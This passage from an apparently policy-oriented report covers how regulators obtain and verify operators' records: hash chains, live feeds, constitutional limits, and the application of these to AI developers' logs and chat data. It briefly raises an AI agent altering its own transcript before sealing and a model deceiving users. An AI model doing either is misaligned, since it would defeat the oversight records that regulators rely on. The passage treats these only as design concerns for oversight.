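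A board with members from government and industry decides what MITRE studies. MITRE starts its analysis from raw recordings but removes the details that identify airlines and crews before it shares its findings. FAA officials therefore learn about hazards across the whole system, but they cannot use ASIAS to check a named airline's flights, so ASIAS does not give them direct access to the recordings.

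Section 13.401 of the federal aviation rules also bars the FAA from using flight data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The airlines wanted this protection because collecting the data was voluntary. An airline that expected a fine for every fast approach could leave the programme, and then neither it nor the government would know about the runway.

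As a result, airline inspectors get less from the data than people who study aviation as a whole. In December 2013, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the programme showed promise but that inspectors' access to it remained limited. By contrast, a slaughterhouse vet can open one plant's footage and act on it, but her powers do not give her a picture of the whole industry.

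### Cockpit recordings after a crash

Large passenger aircraft must carry a flight data recorder, which stores technical readings, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the crew's conversation and other sounds. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, takes both recorders without depending on the airline's goodwill and reads them in its own laboratory. It gets the complete recording of an identified flight, which the FAA never gets through ASIAS.

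The law offsets this intrusion by limiting what officials can do with the recording. The board determines causes and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline. It may not publish the audio, but it publishes the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. The FAA can impose penalties, but its own regulations bar it from using the voice recording in a civil penalty case or an action against a licence. Pilots accept being recorded in the cockpit partly because of these limits.

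Officials promise similar restraint in using data from the two aviation systems, but for different reasons. Airlines can withhold flight data from a voluntary programme, so the promise encourages them to keep sharing it. Airlines may not remove the voice recorder, so the promise about its recordings mainly protects the crew. Neither arrangement would suit a regulator whose purpose is to catch and punish violations, as slaughterhouse inspectors do with footage.

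Investigators can still lose evidence from a compulsory recorder if it doesn't keep recordings long enough. For many years, cockpit voice recorders had to keep only the last two hours of sound. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder in time. It recorded over the sounds of the event, so investigators lost a recording they had a clear legal right to hear. Congress responded later that year by ordering a move to recorders that keep 25 hours.

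### How to show that nobody changed the record

Investigators traditionally prove that a recording is genuine by accounting for everyone who has handled it. The Food Standards Agency tells slaughterhouse vets to have the operator hand over the footage directly, and to let no one else take control of it before an investigator collects it. While waiting, an inspector may film the screen with a phone. These steps protect the footage only from the moment of the request, not during the preceding weeks when the operator had the only copy.

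A hash chain can cover those weeks. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry affects every fingerprint after it.

Suppose the pressurised tank's log has three readings, 4.0, 7.4 and 4.1 bar, stored in tenths of a bar as 40, 74 and 41. A toy hash function adds each new reading to the previous fingerprint, squares the sum, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so its fingerprint is the remainder of 40² = 1,600, which is 603. For the second, 603 + 74 = 677, and 677² leaves a remainder of 706. For the third, 706 + 41 = 747, and 747² leaves a remainder of 686.

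Now the plant changes the second reading from 7.4 to 4.2 bar to hide the jump.

| Entry | Original reading | Original fingerprint | Altered reading | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 603 | 40 | 603 |
| 2 | 74 | 706 | 42 | 276 |
| 3 | 41 | 686 | 41 | 789 |

The third reading is the same, but its fingerprint has changed from 686 to 789. An official who received 686 on the night can detect the change months later, even if she kept none of the readings, by recalculating the chain from the plant's log and comparing the last number with hers.

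The check works only if she has that number. If the plant holds both the log and all the fingerprints, it can change the reading, recalculate the chain and present 603, 276 and 789 as the original, and nothing in the log would reveal the change. The operator must therefore send the latest fingerprint to the regulator or another outsider soon after the event. Denmark's token has the same purpose, but it lasted 24 hours, which left a company most of a day to make changes.

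The toy function is also too weak for real use. Changing the second reading from 7.4 to 71.4 bar would still produce the fingerprint 706, so a forger could make that change and leave the rest of the chain intact. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. Nobody has publicly shown a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

### Unaltered does not mean complete

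A hash chain can show that a log has not changed since an outsider received its fingerprint, but not that the operator logged every event. If the tank's software discards the 7.4 reading before it reaches the log, the chain contains only 40 and 41, with the fingerprints 603 and 981. That chain is valid, and the official's copy of the last fingerprint will match it.

The method also cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it. If a faulty or doctored gauge shows 4.2 bar instead of 7.4, the log will contain 40, 42 and 41 from the start. Its fingerprints will be 603, 276 and 789, the same as in the forged version. The official will receive 789 that night, and when they check the log months later, the fingerprints will match. If any of the Chinese power plants did falsify their chimney readings, a hash chain would have preserved the false figures.

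Missing entries are easier to find when a log records at regular intervals. The tank's log should contain 3,600 entries an hour, so an hour with 3,360 is missing four minutes of data. Officials can similarly check a camera that must run whenever animals are present by comparing its recordings with delivery times. Bets and the actions of an AI agent occur at irregular intervals, so an hour without entries in their logs may be genuine.

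An official needs a second source to check records like these. Danish companies also file an end-of-day report, which the authority can compare with the individual records. This will catch a file lost on the way to the SAFE, but the company produces both sets of figures and could leave a bet out of each. Bank payments are a better check because another business records them. An inspector could also place a bet herself and look for it in the vault, as the New Zealand researchers did with their dummy birds.

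Such tests have to cover the point where the recording is made. A sealed store for an AI developer's logs, for instance, would not protect a transcript from changes the agent or its software made before it was sealed.

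## Live feeds to the regulator

Even with a sealed store, some time passes between an event and when the operator seals the record of it. A live feed cuts that time to minutes or seconds, so the operator has almost no time to edit the record, and officials may be able to act before an accident gets worse.

The regulator can act in time only if someone is watching the feed when a problem appears, but preventing edits doesn't require live viewing as long as the regulator stores its copy and can read it later. A feed that works well for one purpose can therefore be of little use for the other.

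### Four conditions for acting in time

Officials can use a live feed to prevent harm only if the harm develops slowly enough for them to respond, someone is watching the feed, that person has the authority to act, and the operator remains responsible for safety.

The pressurised tank spent four minutes at 7.4 bar before the night shift vented it. Suppose the reading takes one minute to reach the regulator. The duty officer then needs two minutes to notice it and rule out a faulty gauge, and three more to reach the control room by phone. She gets through six minutes after the pressure jumped, two minutes after the shift vented the tank. If the tank had burst during those four minutes, the feed would have recorded it, but the regulator could not have helped prevent it. Six minutes would be quick enough if the pressure had risen gradually over an afternoon.

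Watching a live feed around the clock is also expensive, because a week has 168 hours and keeping one person at the screen takes more than four full-time staff, even before holidays and illness. That person needs the legal power to act, such as by ordering a shutdown or warning the neighbours, and must know the plant well enough to use that power safely. For example, an officer who orders the operators to vent a tank may not know that a maintenance crew is standing next to the vent.

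The last condition is that the plant's staff don't come to rely on the regulator to warn them. If the night shift expects a call whenever the pressure becomes dangerous, it may wait for the call instead of acting, in which case the feed would make the plant less safe.

### Nuclear plants in an emergency

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, depended on a voice line for its readings. According to the NRC's guidance in *Emergency Response Data System*, passing on and checking the figures took too long and used up experts' time, and errors sent people looking for problems that did not exist.

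The NRC therefore set up an automatic link to plants' computers in the early 1990s. A plant that declares an emergency classed as an "Alert" (the second-lowest of four classes) or higher must switch on the link as soon as possible, and within an hour at most. Its computer then sends a new set of readings every 15 seconds.

The required list has 23 kinds of reading for boiling-water reactors and 30 for most pressurised-water reactors. The readings cover the reactor core and its cooling water, the containment building around the reactor, any escaping radioactivity, and the wind and other weather at the site. A tag on each value indicates whether it is reliable. Where a plant has several sensors for the same thing, the NRC prefers the one with the widest range. For example, it prefers a containment pressure gauge that reads up to 100 pounds per square inch to a more accurate one that stops at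 5, because the pressure could exceed 5 in an accident.

NRC staff use the readings mainly to check the operator's advice to state and local authorities about protecting the public. If radiation at the plant's vent is rising and the wind is blowing towards a town, they can judge whether the operator is right to recommend evacuation. States within ten miles of the plant can ask to see the data, so that they and the NRC work from the same numbers. The NRC can also offer the operator technical help, but it cannot control the reactor.

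This arrangement meets the four conditions fairly well for advice on evacuation. Evacuation decisions usually unfold over hours, the NRC has an operations centre to receive the data, officials have a defined job to do with it, and the operator still runs the plant. The system would be a poor choice for stopping an accident in its first minutes, because the data may not arrive until an hour after the declaration.

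The link also does little to prevent concealment. The NRC cannot start it, and the plant has to send readings only from the moment the link starts, describing earlier events by phone. An operator that was slow to declare an emergency could therefore keep the beginning of the accident off the feed, although the NRC's inspectors at the plant might notice. The NRC encourages plants to transmit all the time so that nobody has to remember to switch on the link in a crisis. Continuous transmission would also give officials the readings from before the declaration.

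Participation was voluntary at first but is now compulsory for every operating plant. CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, a copy of the federal rules, still listed the system in August 2026. The NRC tests each link every three months.

### Drilling data after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The rig had been sending live readings to shore at the time. Lawyers for the presidential commission on the disaster found that the companies had assigned no one onshore to watch those readings for signs of a blowout.

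Several investigations recommended better use of monitoring data. In April 2015, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the US offshore drilling regulator, proposed requiring live monitoring of the riskier kinds of well. The proposal, reprinted in the National Academies' *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Relevant Real-Time Monitoring Provisions*, covered the well's fluids, conditions down the hole, and the controls of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal the well in an emergency. Companies would have had to send this data to their own staff on shore.

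BSEE had also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, how it should use live data itself. An internal BSEE report from 2014 had raised ideas including a monitoring centre run by the regulator. The National Academies' *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* concluded in 2016 that such a centre for the Gulf was "not warranted" and would not be effective at the time. It cited staffing, the law and the state of the technology as obstacles to many of the 2014 report's ideas. It opposed requiring continuous remote monitoring on every well and recommended letting companies choose where to use it according to the risk.

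The committee thought inspectors could get more from the data by reviewing it before a visit. An inspector who has read a rig's records knows what to look at on arrival. Participants at the committee's workshop also suggested that officials could start by remotely watching the frequent tests of blowout preventers. These tests have a set time and a clear result, so officials would not need to watch around the clock.

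Much of the committee's evidence on responsibility came from the companies, whose representatives all wanted decisions to stay on the rig. The companies had an interest in that arrangement, but there is also a practical reason for it. The National Academies wrote that remote data do not always provide the necessary context. Someone looking at a graph in an office cannot hear a pump change its note or see mud coming over the side, as a driller can.

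BSEE issued its final rule in April 2016, while the committee's report was in its last stage of review. The rule was less strict than the proposal, and BSEE relaxed it further in 2019.

| | Proposal, 2015 | Final rule, 2016 | Revision, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company sends the data | To shore, immediately | To shore, as the rig gathers it | To its monitoring staff, wherever they are, as the rig gathers it |
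| Who monitors it | Qualified staff on shore, in continuous contact with the rig | Qualified staff on shore, under a plan the company writes | Qualified staff separate from the rig crew, under a plan the company writes |
| When the company reports a loss of monitoring | Immediately, for any loss | For significant or prolonged interruptions | For significant or prolonged interruptions |
| When the regulator sees the data | On request | On request | On request |

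Companies had objected that compulsory monitoring from shore would make the crew slower to respond and less accountable. BSEE (2016) replied that it wanted an "additional pair of eyes" and had never meant to move control of the well ashore. It dropped the requirement for continuous contact to make this clear.

Opponents of the 2019 changes pointed to the investigations after Deepwater Horizon and said oversight would suffer if companies no longer had to send data ashore. BSEE answered that specialists could now follow a well on a tablet from anywhere, and that most companies already used many of the monitoring capabilities in question. It refused the industry's request to reduce how long companies must keep the data from two years to 90 days.

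The regulator, BSEE, never gave itself a live feed, even in its strictest proposal. The rule as of January 2025, reproduced in FindLaw's *What are the real-time monitoring requirements?*, requires companies to make all the monitoring data available to BSEE when it asks. The lack of a live feed is defensible for a blowout, because the crew may have only minutes to close the well and an official on shore is unlikely to help them do it faster. But a regulator investigating afterwards must rely on a record that has been in the company's custody since the accident.

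### Chimneys wired to the regulator

Some pollution regulators receive monitoring data live from the plants they oversee, as China's do from coal power plants. India's Central Pollution Control Board has required plants in the most polluting industries to connect their monitoring instruments to the authorities since 2014. With a live feed, a plant cannot look at the day's emissions before deciding what to report.

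Plants can still tamper with a reading before they send it, so a reading can be false even if it arrives on time and nobody edits it afterwards. A typical system draws gas from the chimney through a probe and passes it to an analyser, which produces an electrical signal. Software multiplies the signal by a calibration factor to get a concentration, and a data logger sends the result to the regulator. If the legal limit is 200 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre and the chimney emits 300, someone can change the calibration factor from 1 to 0.6 and the regulator will receive a reading of 180.

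This kind of tampering has been reported in both countries. Plants have changed instrument settings, capped the values that the software can send, or diluted the gas sample with clean air. China has prosecuted people for falsifying automatic monitoring data. These cases can't show how common the practice is, because they include only the tampering that officials detected. But they are consistent with the mismatch between chimney readings and satellite data at China's coal plants.

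An inspector can catch the altered calibration factor by feeding the analyser bottled gas of known concentration. If the gas contains 300 milligrams per cubic metre and the screen shows 180, the reading is wrong. This test would miss clean air entering at the probe, because the bottled gas never passes through the probe. The inspector would have to check the probe as well, or feed the gas in there.

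A plant can also disconnect its feed. Some outages are genuine, so a regulator cannot treat every gap as fraud. The US sulphur dioxide trading programme fills gaps with deliberately high estimates, which get higher as a monitor's record of downtime worsens, so plants have a reason to keep their monitors working.

Despite the tampering, a live feed does make concealment harder. An operator who wants to defeat it must decide to cheat in advance and leave the altered equipment in place, where an inspector could find it. A live feed is more effective against a cover-up that starts after an unexpected event. The plant with the tank, for example, could not have prepared to hide a pressure jump it did not expect.

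### Drawing data from Rwanda's banks

Banks usually fill in forms for their supervisor. Rwanda's central bank, the National Bank of Rwanda, instead built a data warehouse that draws figures directly from the computer systems of banks and other financial companies, typically once a day and more often for mobile money companies. Daily collection is too slow to count as a live feed as defined here, but it has the similar purpose of getting data to the regulator without an employee preparing a summary.

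The central bank can also use the data to investigate new questions. If officials begin to worry about loans to coffee exporters, they may be able to search data they already hold. A supervisor relying on forms would have to design a new one and wait for the banks to complete it.

As in the Danish gambling vault, though, someone has to fit the companies' records into a standard format. The records the central bank receives also reflect the banks' own judgements. If a borrower has stopped paying and the bank lends him the money for the next instalment, its system may record the loan as healthy. The central bank will receive that record promptly and in full, but only an examiner who opens the loan file is likely to discover the problem.

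### Watching a platform run a test

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires services such as social media and search engines to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Section 100 of the Act lets Ofcom require a company to show its systems, including its algorithms, operating in real time. Officials can also watch the results of a test as the company runs it.

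Suppose Ofcom doubts that a platform's software recognises illegal videos. It could send the platform a set of sample videos, some of them illegal, and have the company's staff run the software on them. Ofcom expects its officials will usually watch by screen sharing, for example on a video call. They would see each video the software missed, so the company could not leave out unfavourable results when reporting. Ofcom can use this power to watch remotely even if the company has no premises in the UK. In that case, its power to view tests on a company's own equipment would not help.

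The Act requires Ofcom to use the power in proportion to what it needs the information for, and bars it from demanding legally privileged material. Ofcom must authorise its viewers in writing, and they must prove their identity if the company asks. Ofcom must also give the company at least seven days' notice.

The company's employees carry out the test, so Ofcom's officials cannot operate the service themselves. They also cannot make a company weaken its encryption. Ofcom says in its guidance that it does not expect to order open-ended or continuous tests, will try to avoid viewing irrelevant personal data, and will typically reserve remote viewing for serious or complex cases. It will record a session only where necessary and proportionate. It will probably also require the results in writing, so that it has the kind of record that officials lacked after the Cruise meeting.

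These limits make the power easier to accept, but also narrower. A company has a week to prepare, and Ofcom usually expects the test to run on separate test servers, so the software may not behave exactly as it does for the public. Ofcom mostly expects to receive the results as averages or totals. Officials choose what to test and see the results as they appear, which gives them more than a written report would. But they learn only how the system handled a planned test, and would need stored records to find out what it showed a particular child last month.

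### Who is responsible once officials can see?

An operator that sends its readings straight to the government may treat official silence as approval. After an accident, it could argue that officials had the same information and raised no objection. Crews might also defer to whoever is watching, as the drilling companies warned. Regulators usually respond by limiting the watcher's role: NRC staff only check and advise, and Ofcom's viewers cannot operate the controls. A law can also state that receiving data does not mean approving what it shows.

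That keeps the operator legally responsible but does less to protect the regulator's reputation. If a tank explodes while its pressure readings sit unread on a government server, people will still ask why nobody looked. A regulator that wants a feed only as evidence should therefore announce beforehand that nobody is watching it live, so that neighbours and crews have no reason to rely on it for warnings.

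Another objection is that officials would receive more data than they could monitor. The National Academies warned that large volumes of live data would become harder to manage as sensors improved, and where real emergencies are rare, even a good alarm system can produce mostly false alarms. The nuclear system avoids much of this problem by sending a short list of readings only after the plant has declared an emergency, but officials then depend on the operator to recognise and declare it. A regulator concerned mainly with edits to the data has an easier task, because it can store everything and search it only when a question comes up.

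Security is harder to settle because each connection gives attackers another possible way into the plant, and the regulator's server holds many companies' data in one place. The National Academies noted that manufacturers had not designed many rig control systems with internet connections in mind.

Engineers can reduce the danger a live feed poses to the plant. The NRC cannot start a connection, and where its link could reach a reactor's safety systems, the operator must install devices that isolate them. A fault or break-in at the NRC should therefore not let anyone run the reactor. The data travels through an encrypted tunnel, and state officials can see data only from plants whose emergency zones include their territory.

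Isolation does not protect data that has already reached the regulator. Stolen reactor temperatures would have relatively little commercial value, but stolen bank records could expose thousands of customers, and a live feed from an AI developer might contain source code. Screen sharing avoids accumulating this data but leaves the regulator with little to examine later. A regulator that wants only to prevent edits can instead take the latest fingerprint of the operator's log every few minutes and leave the log itself with the operator.

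## Constitutional and privacy limits on compelled access

A regulator that leaves the log with the operator still needs a legal right to inspect it. In the United States, the main limit on that right is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bars unreasonable government searches of businesses as well as homes. People in the recordings also have privacy interests, which the company might not defend.

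### A chance to object before the penalty

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, and to keep the register for 90 days. Any police officer could demand to see it. A hotelier who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Motel owners sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

The U.S. Supreme Court treated the register check as an administrative search, an inspection to check compliance with regulation rather than to investigate a crime. An officer doesn't need to suspect a violation to conduct such a search. But unless the company consents or there is an emergency, it must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. Los Angeles gave hoteliers no such chance. The Court pointed out that even if officers had searched a hotel ten times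 a day for three months and found nothing wrong, its owner would still risk arrest by refusing the next search.

This requirement is fairly light. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form demanding the records, and most businesses will comply. A business that objects can ask an administrative law judge to cancel the demand, and an officer who suspects tampering can guard the register until the hearing. Los Angeles argued that any delay would let hoteliers falsify their records. The majority rejected this because police could still make a surprise inspection by getting a warrant without telling the hotel. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought a spot check limited to the register was reasonable without any of these steps. The legal news site SCOTUSblog concluded that many government inspection programmes would probably need to be re-examined.

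American officials could not copy the Danish gambling authority, which logs in to companies' servers at will, unless the law gave companies a chance to object without penalty. This is easier with a sealed store, because the records are safe while a judge considers the objection. It is harder with a live feed, because an objection is of little use once the data has left the company. A legislature could let the company contest the feed's scope before it starts, but *Patel* does not settle whether that one hearing would be enough for years of data.

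### The exception for closely regulated industries

Some businesses get less protection. On 17 November 1982, police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles he had bought. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. Burger said the search was unconstitutional.

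In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), the majority disagreed. It reasoned that the owner of a business in a closely regulated industry has a reduced expectation of privacy there, so officials may inspect without a warrant if they meet three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work. Stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors needed surprise.
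- The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant. Owners must be able to tell from it that inspections will take place and for what purpose, and it must limit when, where and what inspectors may search.

The majority added that such an inspection does not become unlawful because the inspector may come across evidence of other crimes.

By 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and must follow sanitary rules, because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Lower courts have added a few more, including trucking.

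State constitutions can also be stricter than the federal one. New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). New York courts could therefore strike down a state law that let officials inspect AI developers without a warrant, even if the law satisfied the federal test.

### Trackers on trucks and on charter boats

Two federal appeals courts have considered devices that record where people go at work. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit upheld the logging devices that replaced truckers' paper logbooks, ruling that inspecting the data fell within the exception for closely regulated industries. The ruling became final in June 2017, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the truckers' appeal (Holland & Knight, 2017).

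In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit struck down a rule that required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry location trackers. These boats typically take six to eight passengers fishing or sightseeing.

| | Truck logging devices | Charter-boat trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Who required them | Congress, by a specific law in 2012 | An agency, under a general fisheries law |
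| Location recorded | To within about a mile | Exact position |
| When they record | At set moments, such as engine start, a change in the driver's status and once an hour while driving | At least hourly, day and night, including private trips |
| Evidence of false reports | Drivers regularly falsified paper logs | The government's lawyer could not name a case |
| Closely regulated industry? | Yes | No |
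| Outcome | Upheld | Struck down |

The charter-boat ruling is a weaker privacy precedent than its outcome suggests, because the Fifth Circuit expressly left the Fourth Amendment question open. The judges wrote that the rule very likely violated the amendment, but they based their decision on other grounds. They held that the fisheries law did not authorise the trackers, and that the agency had neither justified their cost nor answered the captains' privacy objections.

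The judges also doubted that the government would learn much from the trackers. Captains already had to declare each trip and report their catch, and the agency said the trackers would verify those reports. They accepted that an agency may check reports before it has caught anyone lying. However, a tracker shows only where a boat is, not whether anyone aboard is fishing or what they catch. To supply this information, an owner earning about $26,000 a year would have had to pay $3,000 for the device and up to $75 a month in fees.

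The truckers' case shows how collecting less data can help a rule survive a court challenge. The drivers argued, among other things, that the devices were unlawful because drivers still enter some of their work by hand, so the devices weren't fully automatic. The Seventh Circuit replied that a fully automatic device might need constant video or body sensors to tell whether a driver was working, which would be "breathtakingly invasive". Congress had told the agency to consider drivers' privacy and to prevent harassment. The same court had thrown out an earlier version of the rule in 2011 because the agency had not dealt with harassment.

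A legislature that wants officials to inspect AI developers' logs should therefore say so in the statute instead of leaving an agency to infer the power from general wording. It should also be able to explain what officials would learn from the logs that is not in the developers' reports.

### Whether AI development would count as closely regulated

None of these rulings concerned an AI developer. The Fifth Circuit considers four factors: the history of warrantless searches in the industry, how extensively the industry is regulated, whether other states regulate it similarly, and whether the industry would threaten the public if left unregulated. Another appeals court seems to treat the last factor as a requirement.

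The best argument for including frontier developers is the danger of their work. A company whose models broke into another company's systems during a test would struggle to claim that its work poses no inherent risk. The industry's newness does not rule out including them either. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier warning that it would be absurd to bar warrantless inspections of a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, simply because its regulation was recent.

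The Fifth Circuit also insisted on defining the industry narrowly. This hurt the government in the charter-boat case, but it could help an AI regulator, because the few companies that train the most capable models might qualify as closely regulated even though software companies in general would not. The judges noted similarly that medicine as a whole is not closely regulated, although doctors who prescribe controlled drugs might be.

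History weakens the case for treating AI development as a closely regulated industry, a category to which the Supreme Court has added no industry since 1987. Developers have not needed a licence to train a model, and officials have not traditionally inspected developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ask large developers mainly for disclosures and summaries, so a company reading those laws would expect to file reports, not to receive regular inspections.

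Developers can also argue that their business is not intrinsically dangerous. The majority in *Patel* wrote that hotels are not, even though people can use practically any business premises for bad ends. A developer could say the same about a model that a customer uses to commit fraud. The argument is less convincing when the developer's own agent causes the harm, because the risk then comes from the developer's operations. The case for close regulation is therefore stronger for a company's internal agents than for its customers' conversations.

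A new inspection law can't easily supply the history of regulation needed to justify it. The U.S. Supreme Court said Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its hotel ordinance alone made hotels closely regulated. New York's power to inspect junkyards was only three years old when police visited Burger's junkyard, but the city had inspected junk shops for at least 140 years. The majority saw car junkyards as a new branch of that trade. AI development grew out of the software industry, which has no comparable tradition of inspection. Congress could still create a broad scheme of licences, safety standards and scheduled inspections, which would give a regulator a better argument than an inspection power alone.

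Even then, the regulator would have to show that inspections without prior review were necessary. This is harder to show for records in a sealed store, which cannot disappear unnoticed, than for stolen car parts, which can disappear within days. The argument for surprise inspections weakens as the archive improves, but they would still be useful for finding out whether a developer was running systems that it had not connected to the archive.

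Under current law, AI development probably does not qualify for the exception, and a legislature would take a large risk by relying on it. Letting developers object first is safer and would hinder the regulator little where the records are sealed. A developer can also consent to access. It might separately demand compensation, arguing that disclosing its trade secrets takes its property.

### Reporting what a company finds, and making it look

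The hotel case was about the hotels' rights, not their guests'. Since the 1970s, US courts have generally held that people cannot expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as records of their bank transactions. More recent rulings have weakened this principle. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected the location history that phone companies hold about their customers.

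de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, applies the reasoning in *Carpenter* to conversations with AI. Courts consider how revealing the information is, how much of people's lives it covers, and whether they can avoid creating it. A conversation with a chatbot can directly reveal thoughts that an investigator could only guess at from location data. ChatGPT also reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. The third consideration gives users the least support, because they still choose what to type, but it could become more important as AI tools become a standard part of office work.

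A law requiring a company to search its users' conversations could raise Fourth Amendment problems even if the government does not read them itself. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a company that voluntarily scans its users' files is not conducting a government search. If the law ordered the scanning, the company could count as acting for the government, and each scan might then be a government search without a warrant. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they find, but does not require them to look for such images. A federal appeals court relied on this difference in *United States v. Rosenow*, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

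By the same reasoning, a federal law requiring an AI developer to report a planned attack that its staff discovered in a conversation would be easier to defend than one requiring it to scan every conversation for such plans. A law giving officials a standing right to read the conversations would be even harder to defend, because the government itself would be doing the searching.

de Mello Barreto warns that a duty only to report may discourage companies from looking, because a company that finds less has less to report. Meta reports abuse images that it finds on public Facebook feeds, for example, but it can't scan WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted. AI companies could similarly run models on users' own devices, and some are working on encryption that would let a model process text that the company cannot read. They also have reasons to keep looking, such as protecting their reputations,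 so the size of this effect is uncertain.

A duty to keep records avoids some of these problems. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to record their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because it did not let officials open the banks' records without legal process. This precedent therefore gives much stronger support for requiring AI developers to keep logs than for letting officials browse them. De Mello Barreto suggests further safeguards, including automated searches limited to defined signs of catastrophic misuse, a ban on sending the government unflagged conversations in bulk, and a ban on using the data for other purposes.

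### When a safety record becomes police evidence

Some AI companies already pass conversations to the police voluntarily. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two contrasting cases. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

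These cases show the harm that staying silent can do, but users can't easily find out what the companies' rules are. Cheon and colleagues studied 27 public documents from six American AI companies. None disclosed which specific facts would lead to a referral, or whether the user would be told afterwards. The paper also argues that using a conversation to punish its author needs a separate justification from using it to prevent harm.

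The same question would arise if a safety regulator could read customers' conversations. An official looking for signs that a model had deceived its users might find a user's admission of tax evasion. Under *Burger*, finding evidence of a crime does not invalidate an otherwise lawful inspection. A legislature that wants to keep police from using the regulator's archive as a database would have to explicitly restrict the use of such discoveries.

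Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, generally requires police to get a warrant for the contents of emails and similar messages. Whether it covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. If it does, police could avoid the warrant requirement by getting the conversations from a regulator that could read them without a warrant and share them freely.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

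A federal court has already ordered an AI company to hand over chat logs in bulk. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for ChatGPT logs, partly to find out how often the model reproduced their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

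The sample consisted of whole conversations, including all of the users' prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI said that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant ones. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the matches, which would have let it choose what the other side saw. Judge Wang required the full sample, because conversations that did not reproduce the publishers' work could also bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

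People tell chatbots about their illnesses, paste in contracts from work and ask for advice about their marriages. Software can remove names, addresses and phone numbers from this text, but the remaining details may still identify someone. For example, if a user writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and describes a dispute with her employer, anyone who knows the island will recognise her even with her name removed.

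Three things protected the users: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI kept, OpenAI removed identifying details before handing it over, and a protective order restricted who could read the conversations and how they could use them. Judge Stein also reasoned that users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls the government secretly records.

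The order settled only what one side in a private lawsuit could see for a single dispute, under a judge's supervision, so a regulator can't treat it as approval for standing access. Officials could use the same format, a random sample without names, to study a model's general behaviour, such as how often it gives dangerous medical advice. It would work less well for investigating a particular incident, because the sample might not include the relevant conversation and the deleted details might be the ones that matter.

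### Access with nobody in between

In Europe, the leading ruling on direct state access is *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), which concerned phone tapping. Russian law required mobile phone companies to install equipment that let the security service listen to any customer's calls. Officers were supposed to get a judge's authorisation first, but they did not have to show it to the phone company or anyone else. The European Court of Human Rights found that the system violated the right to respect for private life.

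The judges considered this kind of direct access especially open to abuse because an officer could listen as easily without an authorisation as with one. Russian rules also barred the equipment from logging who had been tapped, so supervisors had no reliable way to discover unlawful interceptions.

Safety regulation differs from the Russian system in *Zakharov*, which operated in secret and could reach anyone with a phone. A slaughterhouse knows that the vet may open its footage, and the vet uses that footage to check the slaughterhouse. The European court also said in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992) that states may be entitled to intrude further on business premises and activities than on private life at home. *Zakharov* is therefore a poor argument against giving officials a link to a reactor's pressure gauges.

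The ruling becomes much more relevant if the regulator's archive contains the public's conversations. An official with a password could search AI logs for a journalist's name without the journalist or the developer knowing. To prevent this, a third party could check that each search was authorised, and the archive could log searches in a record that officials could not erase. A hash chain would work for this record as well as for the operator's. The third party should verify only the official's authority, because direct access would lose its main benefit if the third party also chose the results.

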